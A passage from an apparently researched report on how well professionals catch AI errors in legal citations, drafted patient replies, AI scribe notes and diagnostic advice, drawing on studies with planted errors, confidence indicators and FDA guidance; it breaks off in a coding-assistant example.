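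So the critic is largely right about invented cases, which make up about half of the known errors, but much less so about the rest. Even when carelessness is why an invented case gets cited, better design could still be the remedy, because software can look up a name and number far more reliably than a profession can train every member to do it. The interface also affects whether people realise that they are using AI. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian reported in November 2026 that a British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, and the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

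However, if people learn to check citations by encountering obvious fakes, a tool that produces only real citations may leave its users less prepared for misdescribed ones. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check AI-generated citations by hand. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5, and those who never had averaged 2.8. The survey can't show that the encounters caused the checking, and students may overstate their diligence.

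### The framework applied to a legal research tool

| Risk factor | Legal research tool |
|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | Invented cases, which a lookup exposes; false quotations, which a text search exposes; real cases that don't support the claim, which require reading; missing cases, which require new research |
| **Impact** | Low for a private first look at a topic. In a court filing, fines, lost credibility and harm to the client: an Oregon judge dismissed a $29 million lawsuit over 15 invented citations and eight misquotations |
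| **User characteristics** | Risk is highest for people representing themselves, who may lack both legal training and a database, and for lawyers who are short of time or working outside their field |

Nobody yet knows how often lawyers catch each type of mistake. Williams found that existing studies measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely users are to notice, although New York's court rules rely on careful review by the person who signs the filing. A publisher could test this by planting misdescribed cases and recording how often lawyers notice them.

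## Drafted patient messages and visit notes

AI now drafts replies to patients and the notes that go into their records after visits, both for physicians to sign. Researchers have planted errors in AI-drafted replies to see how many of the errors physicians would catch.

Some clinics use a language model to draft replies to questions that patients send through an online portal. The model receives the question, sometimes with information from the patient's record, and the draft is ready when the physician opens the message. The physician can send the draft, edit it, or delete it and start again. Clinics want the help because the number of patient messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to AJMC (2026). More than 100 health systems use generative AI for their clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

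An AI scribe is software that writes visit notes from a recording of the visit. *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (Gordon, 2026) describes how a New Jersey family practice uses one. Gordon asks the patient's permission, starts an app and puts the phone on the desk. Speech recognition tells the voices apart. After the visit, the software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with the patient's account, the examination findings and the physician's reasoning. Gordon likes being able to look at the patient instead of the computer.

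Physicians checking a drafted reply have the patient's question on the screen, but when they check a visit note, they may have to rely on their memory of the visit.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained a serious error.

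| Planted error | Type | How a physician could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled drug name | False statement | Compare it with the patient's prescriptions |
| Outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination | False statement | Know the current guidance or look it up |
| No response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission | Recognise the signs in the patient's message |
| General advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | Omission, with false reassurance | Recognise the signs in the message |

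In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians handled AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. The drafts contained four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and the average physician missed 66.6% of them. Between 35% and 45% sent the flawed replies exactly as the AI had written them. Only one physician corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one to a patient.

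At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to measure checking will therefore overestimate how well its staff check drafts.

Omissions were not clearly harder to catch than false statements. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, and the overall average implies that about seven caught each of the other errors. With only 20 physicians, a difference of two could easily be chance. These omissions were also easier to detect than a decision missing from a meeting summary, because the warning signs were in the patient's message and any family doctor should know them. Perhaps the physicians read the reply assuming somebody had already considered the symptoms.

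In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% (15 physicians) that they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a draft with an error in it.

The study was small, and no comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of these mistakes physicians would have made on their own. Physicians might catch more errors with patients they have treated for years than with the study's invented ones, but they are also likely to be more rushed at work. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made participants less vigilant. If so, physicians would be even less vigilant with an ordinary inbox, where errors are presumably rarer than four in 18 drafts.

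The pre-filled reply may be part of the cause. It lets a physician check only whether the text reads well, without deciding what is wrong with the patient, as they would have to if they wrote the reply themselves. A product could ask the physician how urgent the message is before showing the draft. The simulation didn't test this, so it is unknown whether it would have helped with the blood clot.

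### Editing can take as long as writing

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tried to estimate how much work drafts leave for clinicians. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They used nearly all of these to train models and tested the drafts on about 700 messages, some of them partly synthetic.

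The researchers estimated how much editing the AI's drafts would need, but did not observe clinicians editing them. For each message, a judge model compared the AI's draft sentence by sentence with a reply written by a clinician, and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete. By this measure, the best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 43% of what the clinician wrote, but about 80% of its draft matched nothing in the clinician's reply.

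Those scores are poor, but a colleague would have done no better. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it reduced editing by 24%. Much of the editing must therefore come from differences in style and judgement, so the amount of editing is not an error rate.

Omissions in the drafts are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and offered a medical assessment in 34%. For small models without special training or instructions, the figures were 2% and 89%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and wrote about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the drug might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A physician who checked the draft only for false statements might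 not have noticed that this question was missing.

Training can reduce this kind of omission. After the researchers trained the small models on examples based on what clinicians' replies contain, 29% of the models' drafts included questions about symptoms.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if the physician edits less than 30% of it. If the physician has to edit 75%, that may take more time and energy than writing the reply from scratch. Physicians have an incentive to send drafts unchanged because that saves the most time, but many of the errors in Biro's simulation got through in unchanged drafts.

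In practice, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts, according to its abstract. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read. Clinicians are probably underrelying on the drafts to some extent, but they may also be rejecting the worst ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed editing. That makes the share of unedited replies in Biro's simulation look high, though clinicians would also choose to keep a draft with a well-hidden error.

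### What visit notes leave out and make up

Visit notes contain serious errors fairly often. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and a panel of models then rejected every finding it could reasonably refute. After this filtering, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

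| What happened in the consultation | What the note contained |
|---|---|
| The clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis | No diagnosis |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| The patient telephoned, so no examination was possible | Examination findings |
| The patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
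| The patient still had to book a heart tracing (ECG) | An ECG performed that day |

The invented allergy could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Some of the other errors may be less common in practice, because the scribes had no access to patient records. A product given the patient's name and sex should be less likely to invent them. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

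Omissions made up 23% of the findings. Earlier audits by human reviewers put them at 54% to 86% of errors, but Fox and colleagues show that such figures depend heavily on the reviewer. Their panel rejected suspected omissions much more often than suspected inventions, partly because it didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere else in the note. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewers were. A hospital comparing vendors' error rates should therefore ask how each vendor counted errors.

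In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis rated 356 drafts of notes on their own patients in 2024. They reported an omission in 18% of the drafts, close to the 15.4% in Fox's audit, and found invented information in 11.5%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

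Neither study measured what share of errors physicians catch. Fox and colleagues counted errors without asking physicians to sign the notes, and Taylor and colleagues counted only the errors that physicians noticed when asked to look for them. *From authoring to editing* finds the same gap in the wider literature, where studies measure the time physicians save and how burdened they feel but not whether they catch errors.

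Edits are also a poor measure of how carefully physicians review drafted notes. UC Davis physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited, which could reflect negligence or a sensible response to good drafts, since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problems. The differences between physicians are more informative. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and it seems unlikely that the quality of the drafts varied that much.

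Clinicians catch some errors that conflict with what they know about the patient. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they described correcting a note that attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient, and others that misspelled the names of chemotherapy drugs. A wrong dose or date that looks ordinary is probably easier to miss.

NYU Langone Health has come closest to measuring this, with a related product that summarises a patient's hospital stay from existing notes. In a pilot covering 100 admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors who then read the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-drafted ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. So some errors got past the junior doctors. NYU Langone has since linked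 every fact in a summary to the note it came from.

### Checking a note after the recording is gone

A link like NYU Langone's requires a saved source. Hospital summaries are based on notes that stay in the record, but a visit note is based on a conversation, and the recording is the only complete account of it.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, sometimes invented sentences that nobody had spoken. Nabla's medical transcription tool, which was built on Whisper, erased the original audio for what the company called data safety reasons, so a physician who suspected an invented sentence could not play back the conversation.

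A transcript doesn't fully replace the audio. If the software mistakes the name of a skin cream for that of an allergy pill, the pill will appear in both the transcript and the note. Comparing the two wouldn't reveal the error, so a reader would need the recording to find it. If both the recording and the transcript are gone, the note can only be checked against the memories of the people in the room. Those may be enough for a physician who signs the note right after the visit, but not for a specialist who reads it a year later or a patient who disputes it.

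According to Gordon, most AI scribes still delete both the recording and the note they generated after a set period. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that retention varies between vendors, and that tools which don't store recordings and transcripts may make it harder for hospitals to assess accuracy independently. If a hospital keeps neither the recording nor the AI's first draft, it also can't work out which errors its physicians corrected. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that there are no established standards for keeping these records as an audit trail.

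Patients have good reasons to want recordings deleted. A recording may include a diagnosis they have told nobody about, or remarks by a relative, and a leak could do them serious harm. These risks justify a time limit and tight security, but not erasing the audio before anyone can use it. A scribe could keep the recording until the physician has signed the note and the patient has had a few weeks to read it, and let the physician click on a sentence to hear the matching part of the conversation. With the patients' consent, the hospital could keep a small sample for longer and audit it.

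Software can't yet take over checking for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox's audit, found that AI models asked to review notes were good at detecting added or altered facts but close to chance at detecting missing ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Both methods also need a transcript.

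Britain's medicines regulator relies heavily on clinicians to check what AI scribes write. Fox and colleagues explain that it doesn't treat a scribe as a medical device if the product only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that NHS patients and staff use 27 such products, and that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England has found wrong drug names and diagnoses in the resulting records.

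### How many errors would reach patients?

The calculation below uses the catch rate from Biro's simulation to estimate how many errors in patient messages would go undetected in an imaginary health system with 100 primary care physicians. Two of its inputs are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients per month | 50,000 | **Assumption:** 25 per physician per day, 20 working days |
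| Replies that start from an AI draft | 20% | Use in New York, from NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* |
| Error rate of those drafts | 5% | **Assumption** |
| Catch rate | 33.4% | Biro's simulation, from PcMED Project |

The assumed volume is plausible for a busy practice. Primary care physicians typically process about 150 inbox messages a day, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. If they answer a fifth of them, as in New York, they send 30 replies a day. The assumed error rate is much less certain. It is close to the share of UC Davis notes with a potentially serious error, but that share may not apply to messages.

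With these inputs, physicians start from 10,000 drafts a month, of which 500 are wrong. They catch 167 of these and send the other 333, a little over three per physician. The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

| Assumed error rate | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 5% | 500 | 167 | 333 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 334 | 666 |

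The catch rate is also uncertain. Twenty physicians each judged four flawed drafts, and if those 80 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 44%. At an error rate of 5%, about 280 to 380 errors would then reach patients. The true range is wider because the judgments come from only 20 people and four drafts. The first row of the table may also be too optimistic, since physicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

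Physicians make mistakes in the replies they write themselves, so not all 333 errors would have been avoided without the drafts. A health system would have to measure those mistakes before blaming the drafts for all 333.

Most of the errors would probably do little damage. A patient may spot a misspelled drug name, and the pharmacist has the prescription. But if only ten of the 500 wrong drafts missed an emergency, and physicians caught a quarter of these, as they did with the child's ketoacidosis, seven or eight patients a month would be falsely reassured when they needed urgent care. The risk is probably highest when a physician is covering for a colleague and doesn't know the patient.

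One way to reduce the total is to improve the drafts. These physicians already miss two-thirds of the errors, so a model that made fewer than 333 errors in 10,000 drafts would be an improvement even if nobody checked its work.

The health system could also have the product ask physicians for an urgency rating before showing each draft. Suppose this took 30 seconds per message and raised the catch rate to 60% (both figures are invented). Physicians would together spend about 83 more hours a month and catch another 133 errors, or roughly 38 minutes of work per error. That time would be worth it to catch a missed blood clot but not a typo, so the question makes most sense on messages that mention symptoms. For those messages, the health system could also skip the draft and let the physician write the reply from scratch.

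## Diagnostic advice to physicians

A diagnostic assistant suggests what is wrong with a patient. Some products analyse scans, while others, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, work from a written description of the case. Their advice is hard to check because the physician usually has to work out the diagnosis again. Unless the product shows something that speeds this up, checking takes about as long as diagnosing the patient without the assistant.

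Good advice can help a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual two-reader system, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The experiments below test what physicians do when the advice is wrong.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

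Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on the standard scale for signs of breast cancer. A suggested category appeared beside each mammogram. The radiologists believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
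|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists were right two or three times on average, and very experienced radiologists were right five or six times. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so their average accuracy over ordinary cases would hardly have shown the difference.

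Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without suggestions. The gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was afterwards, would start with ten correct answers only about 3% of the time, so the radiologists had good reason to think it was better than it was. But an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would start that way about 60% of the time. Many users of a good product will therefore see a similar run of correct answers at first, and they may keep trusting it even if its performance later drops, for instance because the hospital starts treating a different mix of patients. All 27 radiologists had the same start, so the study cannot show how much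 of the later overreliance it caused.

A smaller experiment, unlike Dratsch's, included readings made without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

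Experience fully protected readers in one experiment but only partly in the other. This may be because the AI's annotations showed readers where to look, and an expert can quickly dismiss a harmless blood vessel, whereas a category for a whole mammogram doesn't point to a specific spot. But there were only 30 of these readings per experience level, so the difference between the experiments may also be due to chance.

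### Twenty hours of training

Training physicians to use AI critically is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether trained physicians still follow bad advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

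Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from GPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who didn't know which advice each participant had received then scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

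| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. The last column comes from a statistical model, so it differs somewhat from the gap between the two averages.

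The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received correct advice in half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those cases and all six cases were equally hard, the second group's accuracy on first-choice diagnoses was about 62% in the three cases with wrong advice, compared with about 90% for the first group. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

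The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that it was not enough. It also had no group without AI, which would have shown whether flawed advice is worse than none.

The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 22 physicians. The true loss in the reasoning score could plausibly be 8 points or 20. The physicians all worked in one country and diagnosed written cases without examining patients. Half of the advice given to the second group was wrong, far more than in any product a hospital would buy, which may have made those physicians more suspicious than they would be at work. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

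Training could also make physicians too distrustful of AI. Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had access to it evidently left a lot of good advice unused, and a course that taught them to distrust everything would have made that worse.

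### A traffic light beside the advice

Physicians can't learn from a general course which particular recommendation to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal meant to show them. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a coloured light.

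According to the trial's registry entry, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the light's colour. One of the three raters is therefore the model that gives the advice.

| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests |
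| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100%, which requires complete confidence from all three |

Averaging the models' confidence ratings can hide disagreement between them. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 85%. If two models are 95% confident, the light turns red only if the third is less than 65% confident. A rating of 70% from the third model indicates serious doubt, but the physician would still see orange, the same colour as when all three ratings are 90%. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement. The colours also depend on ChatGPT's test accuracy. If a new version scored 95%, a recommendation with an average rating of 90% would turn from orange to red even though the models were no less confident.

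Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because few design changes have improved professionals' decisions in a randomised trial. But the true benefit could be very small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The score measures the quality of the whole diagnosis, not how often physicians caught errors. The earlier trial used a different model and different physicians, so this result doesn't show that the ratings recover about half of the 14 points that physicians lost there.

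### When the light is green and the answer is wrong

A percentage is less ambiguous than a verbal hedge such as "fairly sure", but it helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations rated at 90% are correct. If the raters are confident in a wrong answer, the green light gives the physician a reason not to check it. The trial's interface kept the standard AI warning on screen even with a green light, but a general warning probably doesn't outweigh a specific reassurance.

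In an invented example, physicians catch 40 of 100 wrong recommendations without a light. With a light, they catch 70% of the errors marked red, 40% of those marked orange and 10% of those marked green.

| Light beside the wrong recommendation | Catch rate | Errors if the raters judge well | Errors if the raters share the adviser's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 60 | 20 |
| Orange | 40% | 30 | 40 |
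| Green | 10% | 10 | 40 |
| **Errors caught** | | **55** | **34** |

Good raters raise the number of errors caught from 40 to 55, even though physicians miss nine of the ten errors marked green. Raters with the same blind spots as the adviser lower the number to 34, so the hospital would be better off without the light. With these catch rates, the light helps as long as it marks more errors red than green.

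Because green requires complete confidence from three models, errors marked green should be rare in the Lahore design. But the trial may overstate how well the models catch errors, because the researchers planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made. GPT-5.1 may well give its own mistakes a high confidence rating, and the other two models may do the same if they were trained on similar text. A hospital should therefore test such a light on mistakes the model really made. The registry entry also includes a plan to compare the effect between colours, which will be a better measure of the light's safety than the overall score.

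The Lahore display gave ChatGPT's accuracy. An error rate might work better, as it did in Vicente and Matute's experiment with tissue samples.

### Reasons, lists and bare answers

A physician can also judge a recommendation by the reasons for it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) compared three formats for AI advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed in the answer. Some had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

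Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with a bare diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with a list, but chance could explain either difference. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. It gives ranges because the rate varied with whether the explanation was correct.

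| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The list did the most harm when its first item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. If so, a list that omits the right diagnosis would mislead just as a meeting summary that omits a decision would. Length can't explain the harm, because the lists and the step-by-step answers were about equally long.

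Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. It did compared with the list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. The reasoning's advantage over the bare answer seems to come mainly from radiologists following correct advice more often and from GPT-4 being right more often (in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis).

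The researchers tried to allow for that difference in two ways. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this removed the cases where the format was most likely to matter. The rates for wrong diagnoses also come from few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with reasoning, five without it and seven with the list.

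Designers have good reason to think a ranked list is risky, but less evidence that showing the AI's reasoning exposes its mistakes. The radiologists' opinions don't settle the matter, because they found all three formats about equally helpful. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, novice medical students did worse when an explanation was misleading, so showing the reasoning probably exposes mistakes only to readers who can spot flaws in it.

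### Do physicians and models make the same mistakes?

An assistant is most useful when it is right where physicians are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this before they adopt a model. Unaided physicians and the model would each diagnose the same set of the hospital's own cases, and evaluators would compare both sets of diagnoses with the correct answers.

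| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Physician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The physicians make 95 errors and the model makes 75, so 75 would remain if physicians always followed the model. If they somehow always picked the better of the two answers, only 15 would remain. In the 80 cases in the bottom left, only the model is right, so its advice could correct the physician. In the 60 cases in the top right, only the physician is right, so the advice could mislead them. Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in both counts.

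The 15 shared errors are the most dangerous because the physician and the model may agree on a wrong answer, and then nothing on the screen would prompt the physician to check again. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% of cases, or about 7 in 1,000. The actual number is about twice that. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, with a stricter limit where a mistake could do serious harm.

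A test based on this ratio can reject a better model. Suppose a much more accurate model made only ten errors in the 1,000 cases, five of them shared. Chance alone would produce about one shared error, so this model would fail by a wide margin, although it leaves a third as many shared errors as the model in the example. Amoei and colleagues also require a minimum accuracy, but a model that meets this requirement can still fail the ratio test. A hospital should also look at the number of shared errors.

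The audit also needs many cases. At the error rates in the example, a model whose mistakes were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients, let alone repeat the work whenever the vendor updates the model. Several hospitals with similar patients could share the work, though Amoei and colleagues want each to use its own cases because the overlap depends on the local mix of cases.

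When physicians and the model work together, their errors may no longer be independent. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a model repeated all of the physician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the physician, and in 3% when it answered first. They therefore want physicians to record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and a second physician to settle disagreements. This procedure is a cognitive forcing function, and it would also give the hospital a continuous record of whether the physician or the model was right.

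Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them early, but made little difference once physicians had formed a first opinion. Asking for the physician's opinion first could therefore prevent some overreliance but increase underreliance. Neither of the Lahore trials tested this order, and a trial that did would be more useful to hospitals than another trial showing that physicians follow bad advice.

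A traffic light uses models to check a model, so overlap between the models' errors also matters. Amoei and colleagues report that, across 2,133 written cases, models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from those of other models. A second physician may therefore be a better check on a diagnosis than a second chatbot.

### The FDA's test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decisions if it meets four criteria. The guidance in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued earlier that month. In simplified form, the criteria are:

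1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

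Software that fails any criterion counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence before it goes on sale. An AI that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, however well it explains its results. An assistant that works from written cases, like the one in the Lahore trials, could meet all four.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for and which patient information it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and what results they got, and that the software point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's information. A developer may meet the criterion in another way.

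Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion because the FDA thinks clinicians would lack time to review the basis for its recommendations. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device. In its guidance, the FDA links this rule to automation bias, which it says increases when there is no time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained where "time-critical" begins.

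The test is weak because it concerns only what the software enables a clinician to do. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had the whole written case and more than 12 minutes for each one, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. A product could provide everything the FDA recommends and clinicians might still notice only 20% of its wrong recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it sets no standard for how many wrong recommendations clinicians should notice. It probably couldn't add one through guidance alone, because the law refers only to what the software is intended to enable.

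The third criterion may encourage a risky format, because the FDA prefers software that lists options, ranked or unranked, to software that gives one specific answer. It won't enforce the device rules against single-answer software if only one option is clinically appropriate. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came first in a ranked list, even though a list sounds more respectful of their judgement. Their experiment used scans, and software that analyses scans is a device whatever format it uses, so researchers should repeat the experiment with written cases before the FDA changes its preference.

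In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's discussion paper rates risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm relying on a wrong output would cause. It also raises the question of whether generalists face more risk than specialists. These points are similar to the impact and user questions in Microsoft's framework. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers had sent hundreds of comments by early November.

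### The framework applied to a diagnostic assistant

| Risk factor | Diagnostic assistant |
|---|---|
| **AI mistakes** | A plausible wrong diagnosis; a false alarm on a scan; a list that lacks the right diagnosis; a high confidence rating for a wrong answer. Physicians usually have to redo the diagnosis to detect these, and have least reason to try when they would have made the same mistake |
| **Impact** | Low if a test would soon correct the diagnosis. Severe if the patient goes home with a missed cancer or stroke, or has treatment for a disease they don't have |
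| **User characteristics** | Risk is highest for inexperienced physicians and those outside their specialty. A long run of correct advice may raise it for everyone, and 20 hours of AI training doesn't remove it |

A product team that plants errors to estimate how often physicians catch them should plant them less often than Dratsch and Qazi did, at a rate closer to the product's own error rate. It should also include real model errors that the confidence rating failed to flag, since these are the ones physicians will see with a green light beside them.

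## Coding assistants: code that runs but is wrong

Programmers have software that checks much of their work in seconds. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and automated tests run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tools catch many of an assistant's errors before anyone reads the code, and the errors they miss produce no visible failure.

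The thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes code that fails to run from code that runs but doesn't do what the programmer asked. The first kind is much easier to count. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models, but not programs that ran and gave the wrong output, so its count mostly covers mistakes that programmers would have noticed anyway.

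### A failure that nobody sees

In an invented example, an online shop asks an assistant for a function that works out delivery charges. The shop's price list uses the code "GB" for Britain, but its order form sends "UK".

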